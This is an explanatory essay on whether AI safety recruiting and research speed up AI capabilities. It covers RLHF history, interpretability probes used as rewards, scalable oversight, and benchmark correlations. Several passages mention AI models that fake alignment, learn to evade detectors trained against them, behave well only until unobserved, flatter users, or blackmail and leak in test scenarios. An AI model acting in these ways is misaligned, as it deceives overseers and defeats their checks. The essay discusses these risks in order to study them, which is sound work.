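# Should newcomers be advised on how to work toward AGI? The dispute over recruiting AI researchers who may also build capabilities

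## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could keep a company's books, write its software and run its laboratory would qualify. Researchers who study the dangers of such systems disagree about how much to help newcomers who want to work on AGI. Typically, a capable student who is good at mathematics and programming writes to a safety researcher and asks what to learn. The researcher could easily recommend probability, linear algebra, how neural networks learn, and how to train a small language model and measure its behavior, but may hesitate because the same list would prepare the student equally well for a job making AI systems more powerful.

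Someone who wants to find out whether a language model deceives its users has to know how to train one, run experiments on it and interpret the results. An engineer who wants to make next year's model more capable needs the same skills. A student would therefore get the same reading list for either job, and may not yet know which one they will do.

Some students see the problem themselves. In *Does robotics capabilities research accelerate AGI timelines?*, a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a final-year undergraduate in mathematics and computer science describes a plan to work on robots that keep learning as they move through the world. The student worries that a design for continual learning in robots might transfer to AI systems without bodies and so bring AGI sooner.

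### The terms

Capabilities work is research or engineering whose main effect is to make AI systems more able, such as training a larger model on more data. Safety work aims to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes severe harm. It includes guarding models against theft, but its technical core is alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend. An example is building a test for whether a model behaves differently when it seems to be unobserved.

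One project can fall under both headings. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which appears in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. In this technique, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more of the kind people prefer. This made models easier to control, but it arguably also sped up the whole field, since a model that does what its users want is worth more to them. When safety work, safety training or advice speeds up AI progress as a side effect, this is called capability spillover. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still lowers the risk on balance, but adds that people dispute which research does.

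Differential progress means advancing safety faster than capabilities, so that the gap between them narrows. Suppose AI models advance by one generation in a year, while methods for catching deception improve enough to cover the next two. The gap has shrunk even though capabilities have grown. People who accept some spillover usually have this kind of trade in mind.

Field-building means recruiting, training and funding people so that a research field grows. A student who starts a university reading group on AI risk is a field-builder, and so is a foundation that pays for a research fellowship.

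### Why speed might matter, and why it might not

The case against faster progress is mainly that it leaves less time to learn how to control powerful AI. This matters if such AI could cause a catastrophe and learning to control it takes years. Competition makes the problem worse because it gives each company a reason to hurry. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, held a strong version of this view. In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Rob Bensinger paraphrases him as saying that researchers already had plenty of AI systems to study, and that their understanding lagged far behind what those systems could do. Soares thought that anyone who declined to speed up progress did some good, even if nobody else followed.

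Many AI researchers outside MIRI also fear a catastrophe. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The survey is evidence of how dangerous researchers think AI is, but it doesn't show that slowing AI development would make it safer. The safety community is divided on that question.

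80,000 Hours gives two reasons for doubt. The world's stock of computing power may keep growing during a slowdown, creating a "hardware overhang" that could let developers who resume later jump ahead very fast, with little time to study the models in between. An unusually responsible company that moves quickly may also keep less careful ones from causing trouble. The first argument holds only if chips keep accumulating while research slows, and the second only if the company really is more careful than its rivals.

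*Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* takes the more radical view that alignment requires more capabilities research, because nobody can align AGI without understanding how it works and nobody understands this yet. Soares accepted that stronger systems can teach researchers something, but denied that researchers needed them before they could start looking for a better path.

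### Who is arguing, and where

Much of the argument takes place in public on two websites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong is a forum of the rationalist community and, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the main meeting place for alignment researchers. It has a more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. The Effective Altruism Forum belongs to a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. The movement's early causes included malaria nets and deworming, and extinction risk from AI is now one of its main concerns.

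Donors with ties to effective altruism also pay for most of the safety research that happens outside companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to powerful AI. (It is the main funder of Transformer too.)

A newcomer is likely to encounter 80,000 Hours early on, through its job board, podcast or one-to-one calls. The next step is often a training fellowship. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors and reports that most of its alumni go on to safety work. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes admission as nearly as competitive as Harvard's. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* examines the projects offered by MATS and three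 similar programmes, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp.

The frontier companies build the most capable models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others. They employ both capabilities and safety researchers, often in the same building, and can pay more than almost any other employer. The average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Researchers outside these companies also have personal ties to them. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from frontier companies, and Transformer reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area commonly have close friends or partners inside such companies. A researcher who advises a student on whether to join one of these companies therefore often knows people who work there.

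### How large the field is

The number of people working full time on reducing risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to a 2026 review of careers in field-building by 80,000 Hours. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 safety researchers in 2026, along with some 300 people for other roles. The fellows of 2026 may therefore outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field in 2025, though a fellowship is a few months of training rather than a job.

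All of these counts are rough. According to the same review, nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses with a staff of seven, work full-time in AI safety. That is hard to reconcile with a field of little more than a thousand people, unless BlueDot's former students make up most of it or the two counts define the field differently. The counts can also easily miss academics who study safety but don't belong to a safety organisation.

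Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that four AI companies employed about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. Both sides of the dispute can use this figure, because it suggests that safety badly needs people and also shows how few of the jobs open to a technically trained newcomer are safety jobs.

It is uncertain how much of the growth came from deliberate recruiting. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the growth to excitement over language models. It also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular field-building project among the most important influences on their path. But the survey only reached people who had ended up in safety, so it missed the people critics of recruiting have in mind, those whom the same projects drew into AI but who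 then went into capabilities work.

### Four decisions that often run together

"Should we help people get into AI?" can mean at least four different things, and much of the dispute arises because people answer one of these questions with an argument about another.

People who run a course or fellowship decide whether to train hundreds of strangers at once, before anyone can know what each will do with the training. 80,000 Hours grants that field-building can steer people into harmful work. It reports that some critics think the field's overall effect so far has been mostly negative, for instance because warnings about powerful AI also drew attention to its economic potential. 80,000 Hours itself judges that such outcomes are much rarer than good ones, based on what its staff have seen rather than on a count.

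Whether to recommend a job at a frontier company depends on the role as much as on the company. 80,000 Hours says "it's complicated". It recommends considering posts in alignment, information security and some kinds of governance, but says the great majority of other posts, from scaling up models to marketing them, mainly speed up progress toward the systems it worries about. As a rule of thumb, it advises against work that has this as a primary effect, though it allows exceptions. It has separately surveyed experts on the narrower question of whether a newcomer should take a capabilities job for a while in order to learn.

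An adviser deciding whether to answer a particular student usually has only one message to judge by, whereas a programme with thousands of applicants can select among them. The adviser can ask about the student's aims, send safety reading along with the mathematics, or not reply. Not replying also has a risk, because talented people have good alternatives and a cold reception may put them off safety work.

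Mistakenly sharing a technical idea is hard to undo, because nobody can take the idea back once others have read it. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, describes how many people reassure themselves about this risk. They reason that thinking about capabilities helps with forecasting, and that researchers at the companies have already thought about them harder than any outsider, so an outsider's post contains nothing new to them and changes nothing. Cameron D. rejects this reasoning, partly because some questions have so many plausible approaches that even experts may not have tried them all. Soares went further and advised against publishing the fact that something is possible, even with the method left out.

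A person can consistently favour training programmes, advise against every company job, answer the student's email in full and keep technical ideas private. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, separates two of the questions. One side of a current debate holds that present alignment techniques will not work on far more capable systems and only help companies release products sooner. The other side replies that these techniques will at least make the next generation or two safe enough to help with the research. Halberstadt considers this a good debate for an independent researcher choosing a topic, but "completely misguided" as a reason to refuse an alignment job at a company, since the company would fill the post anyway.

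### The main camps

The advice reflects different hopes for AI as a whole, which Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, roughly divides into three camps. The first works for a global pause in AI development. The second prepares for the case where no pause comes, in which safety-minded companies would use a lead over their rivals to do alignment research at the last moment. The third, which Alexander opposes and calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), holds that those companies should stop whatever the others do, and that employees who share the worry should quit.

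The balance among these views has shifted. By Alexander's account, the safety community thought a global pause unlikely until about 2023 and mostly prepared for a race, but a pause came to seem more attainable after ChatGPT drew the public's attention. Earlier advice therefore tends to assume that the race will continue, and a newcomer who reads old and new posts together will find that they conflict. Alexander himself wants to work for a pause and keep the company plan as a fallback. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that the fallback amounts in practice to the familiar argument that the good side must build the dangerous thing first.

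Many people hold a mixture of views. Herd and cousin_it (2026) set out to debate the two aims in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged and revised their statements in private until neither wanted further changes, and by then each had persuaded the other on many points.

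## How can help meant for safety make AI stronger?

Capability spillover can start with a person, a technique, an idea, a warning or a company. Some of these routes need several further steps before AI progress speeds up, and they could be interrupted at any of them.

### Five routes from safety to capabilities

The simplest way is for someone trained in safety to change jobs. A safety course uses teaching and mentoring to prepare people to train and test neural networks. If one of them then joins a team that scales up models, the company gains an engineer trained by the safety community. The training doesn't advance capabilities if the person stays in safety, and it advances them little if the company would have hired someone equally good anyway. Exceptional people are harder to replace. For *Anonymous advice*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether to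 take roles that advance capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. One contributor, Expert 9, argues that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a large share of progress. Someone that good who chose safety over capabilities would both speed up alignment and leave more time for it.

A safety result can also go straight into a product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. A recent case comes from Goodfire, a company founded to develop interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used the fact that a language model's internal activity often carries signs of doubt about claims it states flatly. They had a stronger model with web search label claims as supported or made up, then trained small detectors, called probes, to predict those labels from the internal activity of Gemma-3-12B-IT,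 an open Google model. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma must keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the attempt, and the scores serve as the reward in training.

The resulting system made things up 58% less often than the original model, and each score cost about a ninetieth as much as one from the stronger model. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model itself becoming more accurate. The rest depended on running the probes alongside it and using its corrections. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so Prasad and colleagues had made a more reliable product without an obvious gain in general ability.

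Whether safety research makes AI stronger can depend on whether companies have a commercial reason to use it. "Machine unlearning" suppresses what a model knows in a dangerous field such as weapons research. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), it can make models safer but also prevents some legitimate uses of the same knowledge. A company gains little commercially from such a technique and has more reason to want better control of its models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that an uncontrollable system is of little use in products or automated research, so alignment problems may be holding capabilities back.

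Ideas spread more easily than people or products. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3, a design for language models from December 2022. A transformer, the standard design, compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. H3's computation grows only a little faster than the length. Its designers took inspiration from published interpretability work on how models continue patterns that appeared earlier in a text. But to make AI stronger, an idea has to reach someone with the computers to test it and then keep working in much larger models. Most ideas don't get that far, and H3 did not displace the transformer. Keeping the work private also makes it less likely to strengthen AI, as a commenter on *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* observed, because private research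 adds much less to what everyone can use.

Sometimes a hint is enough to pass on an idea. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind and later joined OpenAI, gives an example in *What just happened?* (2026), drawing on a book by Sebastian Mallaby. DeepMind paid fairly little attention to language models until the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving could not tell his new colleagues that OpenAI already had models more than ten times larger than its published GPT-2, but he could tell them that they needed to do better. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model. Soares had this kind of leak in mind when he advised against revealing even that something is possible.

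Warnings about AGI can also backfire by advertising its economic potential, as critics of field-building complain. A demonstration that a model can find security holes may impress customers as well as alarm regulators. Expert 5 objects to showing off exciting capabilities, and to anything that makes AI companies look very profitable, because both bring more people into the field. Ngo gives the example of Situational Awareness, an investment fund he associates with AI safety, which put $400 million into trying to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. Audience responses are hard to control, but Expert 6 thinks the same capabilities result might push some people toward alignment, depending on how it is presented.

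The last route is to found an AI company. Safety-minded founders hope that a careful developer at the frontier will do better research and set a better example than its competitors. They also bring talent and money to the field and add another competitor. Whether this speeds up AI depends largely on the company's restraint, which is hard to maintain when its rivals show none. Ngo credits Anthropic with holding back its model Claude until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. He also argues that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, helped create the race that Anthropic cites as its reason for competing when he led the scaling-up of models at OpenAI.

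### The bottleneck test

A rule against any work that might help capabilities would forbid most of the safety field. Expert 6 proposes a narrower test, based first on whether the work removes a plausible bottleneck to AGI and then on whether the researchers disclose the result. The largest category of bottleneck work is anything that makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world, such as a better architecture, lower-precision arithmetic or improved hardware. Expert 6 thinks published bottleneck work is probably harmful on balance, "but not obviously so", and advises people to avoid bottleneck work unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions, even if it would be a good opportunity to learn.

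Making a model more useful does not by itself count against a project. Training a language model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but in Expert 6's view it barely improves the underlying model's understanding of the world, which is where much of the danger is thought to come from. Useful models also earn money that pays for larger ones. Expert 6 accepts that this matters and lists it as a separate thing to check, along with effects on alignment research and on how suddenly AGI would arrive. The two questions are therefore a first filter, since a project that passes them could still do harm by attracting investment.

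An ordinary student project raises little concern. Expert 6 tells students not to worry, because the vast majority of their projects end up mattering very little, and suggests choosing whichever teaches them the most. The case of the undergraduate who feared that continual learning in robots might bring AGI closer is slightly harder, since a method that let large models keep learning after training could remove a real bottleneck. But a final-year project is unlikely to find one, and Expert 8 lists continuous learning among the fields that look like capabilities work today but may later prove essential to safety. The exception would be a student who had found a cheaper way to train large models and was about to post the code.

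Interpretability is harder to judge, partly because its benefits are still in doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of whether understanding models makes them safer, calls it unclear whether current methods can deal with the failures that tests of behavior handle badly, such as a model that only pretends to be aligned. Most interpretability research also doesn't remove a bottleneck. For example, knowing which part of a network tracks grammar doesn't make the network cheaper to train. But the designers of H3 were trying to remove a bottleneck, and they could draw on interpretability research because others had published it.

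*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues that there is no general answer, although basic findings about neural networks often suggest ways to improve them. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* goes a little further, arguing that there are reasons to keep some of this work private, but it leaves open whether they outweigh the reasons to share it. As its title suggests, the risk should grow as the field succeeds, because capabilities researchers gain little from interpretability work that doesn't explain much.

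Goodfire's probes are a more awkward case for the test. They supply a cheap reward for tasks where no simple program can check the answer. If a shortage of such rewards is holding AI back, the company has published work on a bottleneck, even if the drop in made-up claims is welcome. Goodfire says it wants to guide training, which it calls "an astronomically expensive lottery ticket". Better guidance could give developers safer models and also more capable ones for the same money.

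Many safety researchers have a different objection to this use of interpretability, which some call "the most forbidden technique". They fear that a model trained against a detector will learn to evade it, leaving researchers without a working detector. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that safety researchers have worked on such methods for some time, and that they must study the methods to learn whether they help. As a safeguard, the experiment on made-up claims had its reward probes read the original model's activity during training, so the model being trained could not fool them by rearranging its own.

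### Supervising work that people cannot check

The third case, often called scalable oversight, covers methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Its proponents hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in a long proof can still recognise it once the opposing system points it out. If this works, it gives people some control over systems with more knowledge than they have. It also gives developers a way to train AI on work that would otherwise be too hard to grade.

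Ngo suspects that grading such tasks will be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most oversight methods to be good enough to produce training data for today's models but too weak to reliably supervise much stronger ones. If he is right, these methods would improve capabilities first and might never improve safety. Expert 2 agrees that some of this research is closely tied to capabilities but thinks, "though without high confidence", that it is worth pursuing on balance because a complete solution to alignment will need it.

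Scalable oversight may well fail the first question of the bottleneck test but still qualify for the exception, because it would greatly benefit alignment if Ngo is wrong about how far it scales. Expert 6 recommends discussing plans for such projects with others beforehand, and expects that they will usually approve. One project that happens to affect a bottleneck probably matters little compared with the many that target it directly.

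### AI that does alignment research

People disagree most sharply about building AI systems to do alignment research. Supporters point to the shortage of researchers. If models can run experiments and look for flaws in one another, safety research doesn't have to wait for new researchers to finish their training. According to Ngo, Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and OpenAI before joining Anthropic, has argued for it for many years.

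Ngo objects that a model good at alignment research will be good at capabilities research too, since both require it to write code, design experiments and interpret results. He thinks that if such a programme had existed a few years ago, it could easily have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This is speculative but plausible. By his account, defenders reply that their work matters in scenarios where a model can be good at one kind of research without being good at the other. That could happen where success is hard to score. Researchers can confirm within days that a training method is faster, but they can't as quickly check an argument that a model will stay honest once it is much more powerful.

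*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that faster capabilities research leaves less time for safety research at each level of AI capability. If safety research advances at a rate *r* while AI is at a given level, and that level lasts for a time *t* before stronger systems replace it, the safety progress made at that level is *r* × *t*. If capabilities advance twice as fast, *t* halves, and so does the progress, unless *r* rises to make up for it. An AI research assistant that doubled the speed of both fields would therefore leave safety progress at each level unchanged. It helps only if it speeds up safety more than capabilities. Competition makes that less likely, because it gives companies a reason to put most of their AI labor, like their human labor, into capabilities.

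Some problems may also take a long time to solve however much help is available. Expert 3 imagines one that takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world where disaster comes only 5 years after AGI is invented. Researchers could solve half the problem in those 5 years, so they would have to spend 10 years solving the other half before AGI arrived. Automated researchers might shorten both times, but not if some steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

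The bottleneck test gives little help here. Expert 6 grants that a lot of bottleneck work may consist of helping models assist with alignment research, so an exception for work that benefits alignment could excuse nearly everything. It matters more who controls the system and how they use its time. A tool that a company reserves for safety teams is less likely to speed up capabilities work than the same tool offered to every engineer, though the company can lift that restriction whenever a rival pulls ahead.

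### Measuring the overlap

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capability, though the models they covered are long out of date. They compared 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. The single dimension along which the models differed most accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as a capability score. They then checked how closely the ranking of models by this score matched their ranking on various safety benchmarks, which they scored so that higher meant safer.

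| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists tricks that users have devised | −31.4% |
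| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, including QuALITY and GPQA, which researchers had used in experiments on scalable oversight. A company could raise its score on these just by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Stronger models did worse in other areas. They flattered users more, and they knew more about weapons, as they did about other subjects.

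These correlations show that capable models tend to score well on certain safety tests. They don't show spillover, in which safety research makes models more capable. For example, a researcher can use GPQA to study whether a weak judge can extract correct answers from a strong model, and the correlation doesn't show whether that research makes the model any stronger. Ren and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that researchers tend to drop such careful uses once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving the model is an easier way to raise the score.

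Newer studies mostly test how models behave instead of what they know, and find a looser connection between general ability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were toward dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the least safe, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated for ability, was much safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, likewise concludes that ability and safety improve only partly together. Training aimed at safety made agents considerably less vulnerable than growth in general ability would have predicted.

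*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models with more academic knowledge tended to complete more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge was almost unrelated to how well models resisted jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations were −0.16 and 0.34, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether either had really changed. Models with similar knowledge still differed in safety between companies, which suggests that developers' choices matter but doesn't prove it.

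The choice of score can determine whether a safety benchmark appears to track capability. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks, asks a model to sort records of AI behavior into safe and unsafe. When Wang and colleagues counted mistakes on both kinds of record equally, the results correlated closely with knowledge (0.71). When they counted only how often a model recognised the harmless records, the correlation nearly vanished (0.16). On the benchmark's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical and conceptual shortcomings across the field, so a precise figure for the overlap deserves little trust. These correlations also don't show whether a safety result made later models stronger.

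### Whether the distinction can guide action

Expert 8 thinks the line between capabilities and safety is so fuzzy that individuals often shouldn't use it to choose their work. Research on robustness and interpretability plausibly advances both, and some research that once seemed far from safety is now central to it. Even work that only improves safety can do harm if it hides signs of a later problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Expert 8 would therefore like people who worry about AI to spread out across machine learning, but thinks funders and large companies should still pay attention to the distinction because their decisions affect whole research programmes.

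Expert 9 agrees that safety and capabilities work overlap, but thinks the benefit runs mostly one way. Much of the most promising alignment work also helps capabilities, while capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. The newer measurements fit this view reasonably well. If stronger models do not reliably behave better, an engineer who makes training cheaper can't assume that this will also make models safer. Removing a model's knowledge of biological weapons, by contrast, is safety work by almost any definition. The distinction between safety and capabilities work is still clear in cases like these, and most people choosing a job can tell whether theirs is one of them.

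Ngo thinks the distinction has done damage in the middle cases, because the people applying it had something to gain. He saw this in arguments about overhangs. Researchers would defend speeding up whichever ingredient of AI progress they worked on by arguing that some other ingredient would still limit the overall pace. Eventually, someone in the community had a reason for speeding up nearly every ingredient. He compares these researchers to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble and plans to sell just before it bursts. The bottleneck test can be abused in the same way, since the person who wants to do the work usually also judges whether it clearly benefits alignment. Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs a decision depends on, so that others can hold them accountable if those beliefs turn out to be false.

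## Did earlier recruits to AI safety speed up AI?

The safety community has recruited researchers for more than twenty years, and some of the people it persuaded went on to build the companies and methods behind today's AI models. Their history is probably the best evidence on whether capability spillover is a serious problem, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how AI would have developed in the 2010s without them.

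### Recruiting before 2015

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, began in 2000 as a project to build AI. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to create a "seed AI", a program that could improve its own code until it far surpassed people. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) called this his life goal and said he had to make sure there were programmers capable of coding it. He soon concluded that such a program would be dangerous unless its makers designed it to be "Friendly", meaning it would reliably act in people's interest. The Institute still planned to build one, so it needed recruits who were exceptionally good at AI research.

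Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought the Institute trusted talent too much. His *SIAI critique* (2003) quotes a document in which the Institute expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendly AI. On that view, the main risk was that a recruit lacked ability. Hibbard's objection applied to brilliant recruits too, because he thought history teaches "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He wanted governments to regulate AI.

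Yudkowsky spent several years writing blog posts and a book on how to reason well, partly to find recruits, according to *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor associated with SIAI?*, a LessWrong discussion. The Singularity Institute also invited visiting fellows. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* offered room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other pay. Anna Salamon's *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) told readers not to be intimidated and to "err on the side of sending in an application".

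The Institute also approached people who already worked on AGI. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2011) record that Yudkowsky would attend an AGI conference at Google to make connections for a future Friendly AI team. In an interview published by GiveWell (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said the Institute was the first to alert him to the problem. He also quoted Moshe Looks, a leading AGI developer at Google, who had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky. Tallinn later invested in DeepMind and Anthropic.

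By 2013 MIRI was mostly looking for mathematicians. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who directed large donations, asked MIRI's staff whether they were targeting the right people. He also asked what "Paul", evidently Paul Christiano, was doing. Christiano was developing a piece of mathematical logic that had come out of a MIRI workshop. A few years later he led OpenAI's work on learning from human feedback.

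MIRI's own research contributed little to today's models, and MIRI later kept most of its research private. It influenced capabilities mainly by convincing people like Tallinn and Christiano that AGI was possible and important. Few scientists took AGI seriously at the time, so someone who did had an unusual reason to start or join a company.

### Safety-minded people at the companies

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, had been an early reader of LessWrong and given talks on the dangers of AGI. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls that by 2018 Legg had set up two teams, one to make AGI safe and one to build it. Some staff called the second the "danger team". That team trained AI systems to control virtual bodies in simulated worlds, and as far as Ngo knows its most ambitious project came to nothing. Demis Hassabis, another founder, held nearly all the executive power by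 then.

Safety staff did change DeepMind in some ways. A former member of its communications and policy group, commenting on Ngo's post, remembers the company steering researchers toward dismissing existential risk as science-fiction alarmism. Researchers could acknowledge the risk more freely only after months of internal pressure. The commenter says this became easier as safety researchers such as Geoffrey Irving joined.

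At OpenAI, founded in 2015, the same people often worked on safety and on capabilities. Dario Amodei was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early research agenda, and ran the safety team. He also pushed to scale up the company's language models from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3. He told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Ngo says that Irving supported this strategy and that Christiano opposed it within the company. Ngo believes that Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China.

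Amodei and several colleagues left to found Anthropic in 2021. The company's first paper described training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and presented this as a direct attack on the alignment problem. Ngo objects that the researchers had to build an assistant first, rather than making an existing one safer. That assistant became the predecessor of Claude.

### From alignment proposal to ChatGPT

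Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most debated case. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. Such a model may respond to a question with five more questions, because questions often come in lists. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate good answers written by people, which is called supervised fine-tuning.

Then people compare pairs of the model's own answers, and the developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*. The predicted chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)), so two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.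 They usually also penalise it for moving too far from how it behaved before this step, because too much of this training produces answers that score well but that people don't like.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) explains why he worked on RLHF. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was for people to judge its actions and train it to take the ones they rated highly. He expected this basic method to fail with very capable systems, because their actions would become too hard to judge and because an AI might behave well only until it could get away with misbehaving. He hoped to solve these problems with more elaborate methods in which AI assistants help the judges. But around 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on at all, so he first had to show that the basic method worked.

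Christiano joined OpenAI that year and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He considered using simulated feedback for the first experiment, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing. The experiment succeeded on simple tasks, but an early attempt with language models did not look promising enough to scale up. Irving then built a larger team, which completed its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano's group refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Another team at OpenAI used it to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Christiano had left by then to work on theory.

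The work had admirers among people who feared AGI most. A commenter on *What just happened?* pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the refined version because its designers foresaw that the method would break down under too much pressure and measured how much it could take. Ngo called this surprising evidence, and it moved him somewhat toward thinking that the research was a reasonable bet at the time and only looks bad in hindsight.

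The next step, WebGPT, had a weaker safety rationale. It let a language model browse the internet, and John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on it in 2021. Ngo remembers him saying roughly that models would be more honest if they could look things up. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One commenter, apparently Leo Gao of OpenAI, says he told everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad. A researcher from the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and much of WebGPT's code seems to have gone into ChatGPT, along with ideas from InstructGPT.

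OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application until then. Google and Microsoft began to compete openly, and investment in AI rose sharply.

### How much did human feedback contribute?

Ngo's main evidence that RLHF mattered is a comparison published by OpenAI. The company's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. If training on feedback could make up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, it was clearly very valuable to a company selling access to its models.

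The comparison doesn't show that the small model knew more or reasoned better. GPT-3 may have been capable of an excellent answer but failed to give it because it was only continuing the text. Also, InstructGPT had learned to satisfy raters hired by OpenAI, and similar raters judged the comparison. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, raised this with Ngo. He first thought it made little difference, but later conceded that correcting for it might greatly shrink InstructGPT's advantage.

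It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from RLHF itself. Christiano thinks supervised training on good conversations would have made ChatGPT about as successful. Ngo cites the comparison against him, adding in brackets that the larger model had already had supervised fine-tuning. But the OpenAI sentence Ngo quotes mentions only GPT-3. If that model had no fine-tuning, the result shows the combined benefit of supervised training and RLHF, which is consistent with Christiano's view.

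Two other OpenAI models, discussed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, make a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers, including model-written answers that reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests in which the newer model was better by a real but modest amount. One commenter, however, had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better from the first day. Even this comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed the training data between the two models, and the older one had also learned from people's ratings.

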